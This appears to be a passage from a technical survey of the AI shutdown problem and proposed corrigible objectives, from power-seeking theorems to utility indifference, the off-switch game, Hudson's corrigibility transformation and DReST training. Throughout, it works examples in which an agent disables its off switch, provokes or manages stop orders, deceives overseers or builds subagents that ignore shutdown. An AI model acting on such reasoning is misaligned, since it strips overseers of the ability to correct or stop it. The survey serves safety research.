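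The proofs also concern what an agent learns from interruptions, not what it can work out about them in advance. Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of their result to an idealised planner that no real computer could run, but that planner always assumes its choices will be carried out. An agent whose model of the world includes its own off switch, perhaps because it has read its documentation, could predict that being stopped will reduce its reward and plan to prevent it before anyone has ever interrupted it.

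## When an agent gains by preventing its own shutdown

Suppose the web controller's model of the world includes its own off switch. The controller gets a reward of 10 for finishing a job and 0 if it is stopped first, and a stop order arrives before it finishes with probability 0.3. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. If it disables the switch, which reduces its reward by 1, it gets $10 - 1 = 9$. Disabling the switch therefore gives the higher expected reward, even if the reward function has no term for shutdown.

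In general, let $V_{\text{on}}$ be the value to the agent of carrying on, $V_{\text{off}}$ the value of a stop, $p$ the probability of a stop order and $c$ the cost of disabling the switch. The agent gains by disabling it whenever

$$c < p\,(V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}).$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 3. If tampering only lowers the probability of a stop from $g$ to $f$, then $g - f$ replaces $p$. If the agent values a stop more than carrying on, the right-hand side is negative and the agent gains by provoking a stop, as with the controller that values being off more than being held responsible for a failing disk.

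A more patient agent will give up more to prevent its own shutdown. For the earlier controller with a 5% chance of a stop order at each step, blocking all future orders was worth about 3.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, but it is worth about 83 with a discount factor of 0.99. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves a version of this without assuming a particular discount factor. In the paper's example, an agent that discovers facts would rather find 101 at the second step than 50 at the first, which takes little patience. With a few further assumptions, it follows that the agent will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 later.

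All of these results depend on the rewards in the examples. The theorems below concern how often an agent would lose by being shut down, and whether it will act to prevent the shutdown.

### Counting rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that follow an optimal policy in a finite MDP. The paper takes any reward function, shuffles its values among the states in every possible way, and counts how many of the shuffled versions favour each option. One option beats another for "most" reward functions if at least as many shuffled versions favour it as favour the other, whichever reward function the count starts from.

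Suppose a controller maximizes only its long-run average reward and can settle permanently in one of four states: off, ordinary mode, fast mode or read-only mode. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. Off receives the 4 in six of them, so shutdown is optimal in those six and staying on is optimal in the other 18. If there were 1,000 running modes instead of three, shutdown would be optimal in one of every 1,001 assignments.

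If off is best under some assignment of rewards, the proof swaps the rewards of off and ordinary mode to get an assignment under which ordinary mode is best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so staying on is best under at least as many assignments as off is. With several running modes there are several possible swaps, so the majority favoring staying on grows with the number of outcomes the agent can still reach. The full theorem replaces the modes with long-run patterns of visits, so it also covers systems that move at random.

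This reasoning applies to any single state, but shutdown is special because the agent cannot leave it. Most reward functions give a robot no reason to stay forever in the middle of a room, but it may cross the middle on its way elsewhere. An agent whose optimal policy ends anywhere other than shutdown has to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues use the example of the video game Pac-Man, where death leads to one final screen while survival leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them are very different from the game's actual score.

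Turner and colleagues also measure how much an agent can achieve from a state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

If every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only receive that state's reward. A state from which the agent can choose among nine permanent outcomes has a power of 0.9, the average of the largest of nine draws. Such an agent therefore loses an average of 0.4 per step if it is shut down.

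An agent has much less to gain by avoiding a temporary stop, such as an inspection followed by a restart, than by avoiding deletion. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their power differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of the rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a one-step pause that always ends in a restart therefore lowers the agent's power by at most a hundredth of that range.

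But designers do not shuffle rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permutations are more likely than others in practice. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) develops this objection, arguing that such a result shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Anyone who thinks good judgement won't be enough needs a separate argument.

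Thorstad is right about the logic, but a defender of the theorem can reasonably begin to supply the missing argument. A designer can write a reward under which being off is best, but the resulting agent would switch itself off immediately and be useless. The designer needs an agent that works until someone orders it to stop and then stops, and assigning a large reward to the off state does not produce that behaviour. Thorstad also objects that the theorem is about keeping options open, not seizing control from humanity. That matters less here because this section is about avoiding shutdown.

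The restriction to optimal policies is more serious, because trained agents need not come close to maximising their reward, as Turner and Tadepalli (2022) note. They extend the analysis to "retargetable" decision rules, roughly those whose choices can be redirected by changing the reward. The extension covers many more kinds of agent, but it still doesn't address how training affects an agent's goals.

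### Goals that fit the training data

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts with an agent that has learned to behave well in training. The paper assumes that the agent has learned a goal, represented as a reward function, for which its training behaviour is optimal. Many goals usually meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

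The agent then faces a new situation in which one action shuts it down and the others lead to states that it never saw in training. Suppose its goal makes shutdown optimal. Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward for shutdown, which the agent collects once, and $r_{\text{rec}}$ the reward in some other state that it can reach and keep revisiting. If $N$ is the expected discounted number of visits to that second state, the optimality of shutdown means that

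$$r_{\text{off}} \ge N\,r_{\text{rec}}.$$

If $N$ is greater than 1 and no reward is negative, shutdown is strictly better than staying on only if $r_{\text{off}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{rec}}$. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent can earn $N r_{\text{off}}$ by staying on but only $r_{\text{rec}}$ by shutting down, so shutdown is no longer optimal. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped goal fits the training data as well as the original.

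With $n$ such revisitable states there are $n$ swaps, so at least $n$ times as many goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. With nine states, at most one goal in ten favours shutdown. Patience matters again, because a state counts towards $n$ only if $N$ exceeds 1. For a state that the agent reaches after ten steps and revisits every ten steps, $N$ is about 0.6 at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 9.6 at 0.99.

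Two of the simplifying assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list exclude important cases for the web controller. The first is that rewards cannot be negative, which rules out the failing disk with its damage penalty, where stopping was the best choice. The second is that no state from training can be reachable from the new situation. This rules out a controller that ignores a stop order and goes back to serving ordinary traffic, because it returns to states it encountered thousands of times during training.

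Thorstad (2026) mainly criticises the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals consistent with it. He compares this to supposing that a person's having learned not to steal garden snakes is no evidence about whether they would steal an albino one. Networks learn general features such as "theft" or "a request to stop" and apply them in situations that are new in detail. The assumption also implies that the probability of good behaviour falls whenever the agent gains another bad option, however irrelevant, which is hard to believe.

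The theorem counts goals but does not specify how likely training is to produce each one, and this can greatly change the probability that the agent accepts shutdown. For example, one goal may favour shutdown while its nine swapped versions favour avoiding it. If all ten are equally likely, the agent accepts shutdown with probability 10%. If training makes the first goal 100 times as likely as each of the others, the probability is $100/109$, about 92%.

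A defender can answer that the weights may also favour resisting shutdown. In CoinRun, a network generalised smoothly from its experience and arrived at the wrong goal. An agent trained on finishing jobs, with hardly any stop orders, might generalise "finish the job" more strongly than "obey the engineer". Thorstad accepts that sparse experience of shutdown requests is a legitimate worry and that more such requests in training would probably help, but he objects that the theorem does nothing to support the worry. That seems correct, because the theorem's swap argument would apply unchanged to an agent that had seen a million stop orders, so long as the new situation differed from all of them.

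### From preference to action

Thornley's first theorem needs no reward function and no assumption about training. It concerns an agent that can do one of three things: leave its shutdown button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability $g$; try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to $f$; or try to cause it, which raises the probability to $h$. The choice affects nothing else. Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies six conditions:

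- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on which other prospects are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care in itself whether it tried to manipulate the button.
- It does not care about shifts of probability between prospects that it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
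- It prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it prefers.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the unpressed outcome, and reliably try to cause the press if it prefers the pressed outcome. The proof first uses the indifference conditions to show that preventing the press, leaving the button alone and causing the press all lead to equally good "on" outcomes and equally good "off" outcomes, so the actions differ only in how likely the button is to be pressed. Suppose the unpressed outcome is worth 10, the pressed outcome is worth 0, and the probabilities of a press under the three actions are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Preventing is then worth 9, leaving is worth 7 and causing is worth 1. A much smaller preference would give the same ranking, because in this setting the agent gives up nothing by manipulating the button.

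An agent that was indifferent to the button would escape the theorem, but Thornley shows that indifference is hard to combine with usefulness. Suppose the fact-finding agent may discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts within a life of given length. That makes 36 pairs of one short life and one long one. If the agent can compare any two outcomes, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so it has a stake in the button in at least 30. (One proposed remedy gives up the assumption that it can compare them all.)

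### What a stop order tells the agent

Thornley's agent decides what to do about its shutdown button before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad argues that what matters is how the agent acts after such a request, because the request changes what it believes. If a person who can see the situation asks the agent to stop, continuing is probably more dangerous than the agent thought. So an agent that generally prefers to keep running can still prefer to stop once someone asks.

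Suppose finishing a job is worth 10, but there is a 1% chance that continuing does harm valued at -100. Before any order arrives, continuing has an expected value of 9. The engineer orders a stop in 90% of the harmful cases and in some of the harmless ones, by mistake or for routine reasons.

| Harmless cases in which the engineer orders a stop | Chance of harm, given an order | Value of continuing after an order |
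|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | −37.6 |
| 5% | 15% | −5.4 |
| 30% | 2.9% | 7.1 |

A stop is worth 0, so the agent does better by obeying in the first two rows and by ignoring the order in the last. Thorstad is writing about existential catastrophe, where people would presumably order a stop rarely and urgently, and his point is a good one in that setting. It is much weaker for a web service whose engineer stops the controller every week for maintenance.

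The objection also depends on the agent giving weight to the harm. If the controller's reward leaves out lost customer records, a shutdown order that signals a danger to those records gives it no reason to stop. Thorstad replies that anyone who assumes such indifference to human interests has to defend the assumption, since existing systems can recognise much of what people care about. But a system can recognise a harm without giving it weight in its decisions, and his argument offers less support for the claim that systems do give it weight.

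Thorstad's second point is that an agent may dislike disobeying. Such an agent violates Thornley's third condition, because it ranks a history in which it resisted an order below an otherwise identical one in which it complied. In the opening calculation, a dislike of disobedience worth more than 2 would be enough to keep the switch intact. If the job were worth 100 instead of 10, the dislike would have to exceed 29.

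Thornley anticipated this idea and doubts that training can reliably achieve it. A developer can penalise an agent for blocking the button, but the agent could also mislead the person who might press it, make threats, set up a decoy button or create copies of itself that don't respond. Training against each trick might teach the agent to avoid only those tricks, without giving it a general aversion to interfering with shutdown. The aversion might also be too weak, since it only has to outweigh the temptations that arise in training, and a deployed agent may face a larger one.

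Thorstad answers that developers would need to train this particular aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and resist requests to desist. Thornley has argued that agents will not always do what people want, which is a far weaker claim. Thorstad seems to have the stronger argument about catastrophe in the strict sense, but not about ordinary shutdown, because an agent unwilling to cause a catastrophe can still finish its migration before it reads the stop order.

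### Small changes to a well-behaved agent

Suppose an agent accepts shutdown in testing. Krakovna and Kramar consider a deployment that shares no reachable states with training. Gunter and colleagues ask what happens when deployment differs only slightly from training.

An agent's decision to leave the switch alone is stable only if doing so is worth sufficiently more than disabling it. If the penalty for disabling the switch in the opening example rises from 1 to 5, leaving it alone is worth 7 and disabling it is worth 5. The agent leaves it alone, and would still do so if the probability of a stop rose from 0.3 to 0.35. If the penalty is 3.1, the values are 7 and 6.9, and a rise in that probability from 0.3 to 0.32 reverses the decision.

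Gunter and colleagues build this margin into their first theorem. They assume that in the original MDP, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value reaches a safe, inescapable state in fewer than $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar MDP, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal does so in fewer than $N+1$ steps, provided it does not "play dead" in a state that only resembles the safe one. They measure similarity with a *bisimulation metric*, which compares the rewards and transitions of two models without requiring them to have the same states. The condition about playing dead is needed because an arbitrarily small change can add a lookalike state, and a near-optimal agent may then never shut down.

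The second theorem does not assume that the agent is optimal, so it does not require knowing any reward function. It treats a language model as a fixed policy whose states are numerical representations of its input text and whose actions are the pieces of text it can produce. A small change in the inputs can then reduce the probability of shutdown only by a bounded amount, which depends on how quickly the policy settles into its final states.

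These results are useful to a developer who can keep deployment close to testing, but they assume an agent that is already safe and provide no method for building one. They also define an agent as safe if it eventually stops, so a controller could qualify even if it talks its engineer out of a shutdown order and then shuts down an hour later. Gunter and colleagues consider near-optimal agents for real-world goals extremely unlikely, and expect the first theorem to apply mainly in constrained settings such as chess.

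### Optimal agents and trained ones

It is nearly settled that an optimal agent will prevent its own shutdown if it would lose enough by stopping, can easily prevent it, and has an objective that doesn't penalize disobedience. The designer can change how much the agent loses, how easily it can prevent shutdown, or its objective, but cannot expect the agent to behave well just because it is competent.

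*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the view that override is a cost to agents with almost any goal, but it leaves open, as an empirical question, whether today's leading trained systems represent shutdown as a cost at all. It also cites Turner's own argument that trained policies do not in general optimise the reward that shaped them. A network might have no stable goal for the theorems to describe, or it might have one that includes deference to its overseers. The theorems neither imply nor rule out either possibility.

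The incentive condition suggests what to vary in an experiment. If an agent resists shutdown because it calculates that it gains by doing so, it should resist more when more unfinished work is at stake, when shutdown is more likely, and when it loses less by tampering. If none of these makes a difference, the cause may be something simpler, such as a misread instruction.

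## Objectives under which an agent accepts shutdown

A controller that receives a reward of 10 for finishing a job, expects a stop order with probability 0.3 and loses 1 by disabling its switch will disable it, because doing so raises its expected reward from 7 to 9. Its designer can try to make tampering lose the agent more reward, but a capable agent may find a method that loses less. The designer can instead change the agent's objective so that it gains nothing by resisting shutdown.

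Nate Soares and colleagues set out what this requires in *Corrigibility* (2015). In general, they want an agent that tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes. For the narrower case of an agent with a shutdown button, they looked for a *utility function*, a rule that scores every outcome, under which the agent:

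- shuts down when someone presses the button;
- does not try to prevent the pressing;
- does not try to cause the pressing;
- builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

They knew of no utility function that meets all five requirements. A simple reward for stopping fails. If the controller receives 15 when it is off, leaving the switch alone is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 15 = 11.5$, which is more than disabling it is worth. But provoking the stop order is worth 15, so the controller would do that instead.

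### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed *utility indifference* in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analyse a version of it. When someone stops the agent, it receives exactly what it would have expected to earn by continuing. If $U_N$ is the utility of normal work and $U_S$ the utility of shutting down properly, the combined utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,} \\ U_S + \theta & \text{if somebody does,} \end{cases} \qquad \theta = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}].$$

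In the example, $U_S$ is 0 and $\theta$ is 10. Leaving the switch alone is then worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 10 = 10$, and disabling it is still worth 9. The controller also has no reason to provoke an order, since being off is worth the same as finishing the job.

The shutdown reward need not be exact as long as tampering with the switch carries a penalty. With a penalty of 1, the controller leaves the switch alone if the shutdown reward is above about 6.7. With a penalty of 0.1, the reward has to be above about 9.7. A reward over 10 gives the controller a reason to provoke a stop order, so the acceptable range narrows towards 10 as the penalty gets smaller.

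The agent's reward for shutdown depends on an expectation, so the agent can gain by distorting that expectation. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes an incentive for the agent to make itself anticipate high utility just before it shuts down. Suppose the controller estimates the value of its job from past records and deletes the records of failed jobs until the estimate rises to 20. Leaving the switch alone is now worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 20 = 13$, while provoking a stop is worth 20.

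Soares and colleagues found a related fault, "managing the news", that involves no false beliefs. Suppose a job is worth 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its average value is 10. If the controller arranges for stop orders to arrive exactly when the job is about to fail, every job that runs to the end is worth 20. The reward for a stopped job is based on the average value of jobs that aren't stopped, so it also rises to 20. The controller then receives 20 every time without finishing any more jobs than before.

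An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its switch working, and it may build agents that ignore the switch. Suppose the controller builds a second program to take over its job, and a version without code for stop orders takes slightly fewer resources to build. If "shutting down properly" refers only to the controller's own process, the controller builds that version, and the second program continues the job after the engineer has stopped the controller.

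*Causal indifference*, from *Human Control*, avoids some of this by evaluating the agent as though someone outside the system had set the command. Let $H = 1$ be the command to continue and $H = 0$ the command to stop. The agent picks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)],$$

where $R^N$ is the reward for normal work, and $R^S$ is a penalty of $k$ if shutdown fails to happen. The "do" means that the command takes that value whatever the agent did beforehand, so influencing the engineer earns the agent nothing. In the example, leaving the switch alone scores $10 + 0$ and disabling it scores $9 - k$. The probability 0.3 no longer appears anywhere.

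With a large enough penalty, this agent also avoids creating subagents that would prevent it from obeying. But the proof assumes that the agent keeps the human informed enough to order a shutdown when one is needed, and indifference alone gives the agent no reason to do so. For example, a controller could leave the switch intact but not report a failing disk.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Koen Holtman, 2019) extends the balancing term to an agent whose overseers can replace its whole reward function. When they do so, the term compensates the agent for what it would otherwise expect to lose. The paper models agents that can reason about preserving their own utility functions, and proves that the construction works in a large class of "non-hostile" worlds. In this model, the agents also acquire an incentive to protect key parts of the mechanism. A strong enough attacker can still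 break it. An agent that learns from data would also have to estimate the balancing term, and errors in that estimate could restore an incentive to resist the change or to seek it.

### The off-switch game

Indifference methods compensate the agent for being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead describes an agent that treats a stop order as information about the human's values. The agent tries to serve those values but is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

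Suppose the web controller is considering a database migration that is worth +10 to the engineer with probability 0.7 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the controller defers to an engineer who knows whether the migration is good, the engineer allows a good migration and stops a bad one, so deferring has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. A working switch therefore raises the controller's expected value by 6, which gives it a reason to repair a broken one.

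The result weakens once the engineer makes mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $G$ its value if it is, $B$ the harm if it is not, and $e$ the probability that the engineer decides wrongly in either case. Deferring is better than acting at once when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected benefit it loses:

$$(1-p)\,B\,(1-e) > p\,G\,e.$$

| Controller's confidence that the migration is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to an engineer who never errs | Error rate above which it acts without asking |
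|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A controller that is unsure what an action is worth will defer even to a fairly unreliable engineer, but one that is certain will ignore any engineer who ever makes a mistake. Ignoring the engineer is sensible if the certainty is justified. But if the designer didn't account for lost customer records when setting the range of values the controller considers possible, the controller may become certain that a destructive migration is worth 10. Learning more about the engineer's preferences won't correct this, because no evidence can make the controller reconsider a value it has ruled out. Hudson objects to the game's starting assumption, which is that the agent already tries to maximise a human's utility, because nobody knows how to build such an agent reliably.

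The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. Andrew Garber and colleagues remove this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and find that even an agent that helps a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown.

A small example shows how this can happen. A migration works if the database version suits the new disk's format. The controller knows only the version, the engineer knows only the format, and all four combinations are equally likely:

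| | Old disk format | New disk format |
|---|---|---|
| Database version A | +10 | −10 |
| Database version B | −2 | +8 |

If the controller always defers, the engineer can't tell which version is running. The best she can do is allow migrations to the old format, which average +4, and stop those to the new one, which average −1. This arrangement is worth 2. If the controller instead defers only with version A and migrates version B without asking, the engineer can infer from a request that the version is A, so she allows it only for the old format. Version A is then worth 5 on average and version B is worth 3, so the arrangement is worth 4.

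The best plan for both of them therefore bypasses the engineer half the time, including a quarter of cases in which she would have been right to object. If the controller can report the version, deferring every time is worth 4.5 and becomes the best plan again. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make an agent defer less. A designer who relies on this game should therefore check what the engineer sees when she decides, and not assume that any extra message will help.

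In the basic game, a stop order affects the agent only as evidence about the action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the order separately. Each act pairs a shutdown variable with an ordinary action, and the human communicates both a shutdown instruction and preferences over actions. The paper requires, among other things, that preferences about shutdown and preferences over actions not depend on each other. This suits routine maintenance, where the engineer wants the controller off for reasons unrelated to whether its current job is a good one.

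### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's design works with any ordinary goal, including a mistaken one. It starts by giving the agent an explicit option to refuse updates. An *update* is any change of goal that arrives through a proper channel, including an order to shut down. Each action then has a version $a_0$ that refuses an update arriving during the action and a version $a_1$ that accepts it. If an agent has an incentive to protect its goal and loses nothing by refusing, it has no reason to give up anything for another form of protection.

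The transformation then scores every action as if the agent were refusing updates, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting them:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{1}[i = 1], \qquad \gamma_C = 0.$$

$Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the total discounted reward predicted under the original goal $G$ if the agent takes the action, refuses any update, and then follows the best policy for $G$. The agent receives this predicted total immediately. Its new discount factor $\gamma_C$ is 0, so it ignores its own later rewards, but it still accounts for the future because $Q_G$ includes the later rewards predicted under $G$.

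With a bonus of 0.5, the running example becomes:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch, refuse orders | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the switch, accept orders | 7 | **10.5** |
| Disable the switch, refuse orders | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept orders | 9 | 9.5 |

Hudson's main theorem applies to every *basic* goal, meaning one that does not value preventing updates for its own sake. Under the theorem, the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions would be the same if proper signals could no longer change its goal. The transformed agent can also take the same actions as the original, and earn the same expected reward, up to the first update signal, provided that the environment reacts in the same way to both agents apart from the updates themselves.

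The design also avoids the incentive to distort expectations. The designer can give the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before it carries the action out. Deleting the records of failed jobs, for example, would then come too late to raise that reward, and the agent's objective doesn't include the next one.

Hudson adds a penalty for creating other agents that lack the same property, and lets each agent refuse updates on behalf of all the agents it has created. An update to a subagent then needs the consent of every agent above it in the chain. The designer has to specify which actions count as creating an agent, and the more useful a forbidden subagent would be, the harder the primary agent will look for one that falls outside the definition.

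### Two gridworld tests

Hudson's first experiment extends the off-switch grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. To reach a goal worth 32, the agent has to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represents a proper order, which the agent may refuse, and the other represents an improper interruption, which it can't. Each tile has its own button that disables it. The agent is meant to disable only the improper interruption and accept the proper order if it comes.

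The results below are for the layout with both tiles active, over 64 training runs:

| Agent | Accepted the proper order | Refused it | Disabled the proper tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting shutdown | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Ordinary training | 6% | 78% | 11% |

Since the tile works only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted almost every order they received. The third row shows a risk of hard-coding obedience, because an agent that could not refuse the order often learned to disable the tile that sent it.

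The second row is less informative. A reward of 128 is four times the reward for reaching the goal, so an optimal agent would accept the order. But these agents had first trained on examples of refusing shutdown, and then had only 1,024 episodes to learn otherwise. Under the transformation, an agent receives a bonus for every action that accepts updates, whereas it receives the reward of 128 only when a shutdown happens. The comparison shows that the transformation is easier to learn, but doesn't show that a large reward would never change the behaviour.

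In the second experiment, the agent collects ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update to a policy that collects only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted updates about 98% of the time, compared with 5% after ordinary training. An agent that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervision, picking 0.3 supervised fruits per run instead of 7.8, and collected a third fewer ripe fruits. A large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful. Where fruit was scarcer, agents trained with that reward picked less fruit under supervision and were less likely to be updated. Hudson thinks this is probably because they received the reward too rarely to learn from it.

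### Where the transformation stops working

Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the transformation doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates if blocking them doesn't lower its score. If disabling the switch lowers the score by 0 instead of 1, both ways of accepting orders score 10.5, and the controller may choose either. If killing the process that receives stop orders also frees memory worth 0.1, disabling the switch scores 10.6, so the controller prefers it. The designer must therefore ensure that disrupting any proper channel lowers the agent's score, which requires knowing all the ways to disrupt each channel.

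Stops that the agent can't refuse cause a different problem. If the engineer kills the controller's process directly, the forecast for leaving that route open includes the lost job and falls back to 7, so the controller again prefers to close the route. Hudson's agents are meant to resist improper interruptions, but they can't distinguish these from an emergency power cut by a legitimate overseer unless the designer has the forecast treat the cut as one the agent can refuse.

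The forecast usually comes from a trained critic, whose errors can make the wrong action look better. If the critic overestimates the value of disabling the switch by more than 1, the controller disables it. An error can't make refusing shutdown look better than accepting it, because the accepting and refusing versions of an action use the same estimate.

The agent can learn the forecast without ignoring many real orders, since the two versions of an action have the same consequences whenever no order arrives. Hudson has tested the method only on small grids, though, and notes that even a corrigible system can do permanent damage before anyone corrects it.

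### Preferences only between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes removing the agent's preference about when it shuts down. The agent should satisfy "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown. This means the agent has preferences between many pairs of runs that last equally long, but none between runs of different lengths.

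Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Suppose the web controller can finish 10 jobs and stop tonight, or finish 20 and stop tomorrow. A POST agent chooses at random, and still does so if tomorrow's total rises to 21, although it would always choose 21 jobs by tomorrow over 20 by tomorrow. Assigning each outcome a single utility number cannot produce this pattern. Thornley's earlier theorems do not apply to the proposal because they assume that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes.

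Such gaps in an agent's preferences could let someone exploit it. It might swap "21 jobs by tomorrow" for "10 jobs tonight", and then swap that for "20 jobs by tomorrow", ending up with one job fewer than it started with. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan at the start and keeping to it. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices bind present ones, but a designer only needs the agent to behave this way.

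Real decisions rarely fix the length of a run. They change the chances of different lengths. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called *Neutrality+*. If options $X$ and $Y$ both leave some chance of every length in the same finite set, the agent chooses $X$ whenever

$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l),$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ given that the run has length $l$. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear, so the agent behaves as if it could not influence them.

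In the example, an early stop gives a short run and a finished job gives a long one. Suppose disabling the switch leaves a tiny chance of a short run. Leaving the switch alone scores $0 + 10 = 10$. Disabling it scores $-1 + 9 = 8$, because the agent loses 1 whether the run is short or long. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone, and would do so even if the job were worth a million.

Thornley presents this as a third line of defence, for when developers have failed both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences, such as the difference between satisfying a user and manipulating one. This approach uses the length of a run, which is easy to measure, so a training process can reward it accurately.

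### Training with DReST

An agent that always knows its present state can do as well with a fixed choice as with a random one, so ordinary rewards don't produce POST. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a reward function called "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", or DReST. The agent plays the same small environment many times without seeing or remembering its earlier choices. In round $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

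$$r = \lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of earlier rounds with the length the agent has now chosen, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by $m$ keeps a longer run from earning more just because it offers more coins.

Suppose there are two run lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row. In round 11, the reward for another long run is multiplied by $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and the reward for a short run by $0.9^{-5} \approx 1.69$. An agent with a memory would alternate between the lengths, while one without a memory does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then collecting as much reward as it can. A web controller would therefore have to train without access to its own logs,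 which record what it did last time.

Two scores measure the result. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, where $\Pr(l)$ is the probability that it ends up with a run of length $l$:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l).$$

With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a fixed choice scores 0. *Usefulness* is the expected fraction of the available reward that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

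$$\text{Usefulness} = \sum_l \Pr(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid l]}{\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[C \mid l]},$$

where $C$ is the discounted value of the coins collected. A policy that maximises the DReST reward over more than one round has the highest possible score on both.

The 2024 experiments used agents that stored their policies in tables and learned one grid at a time. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids with the reinforcement learning methods PPO and A2C, then tested them on 200 grids with new designs. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. The default agents were rewarded with the value of the coins they collected.

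| Agent | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

A Neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21 between two lengths, so these agents still chose one length more often than the other. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice made the DReST agents more useful by keeping them from memorising the training grids, on which the default agents did better. Another possible reason is that the DReST agents took more short runs, in which it may be easier to collect everything available.

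After DReST training on written descriptions of similar choices, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, split its answers almost evenly between the best short option and the best long one. In a separate test, models could influence a human overseer to gain reward at the expense of oversight. Models with default training did so 91% of the time and DReST models 47%. That is a large drop, but a model that had only learned to answer at random would also score roughly 47%.

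*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, a revised account of the work, addresses this doubt with larger models and a better test. Its test questions let the model make a longer run more likely. Doing so always raises the expected score but lowers the score for each possible run length, so a Neutral agent should decline.

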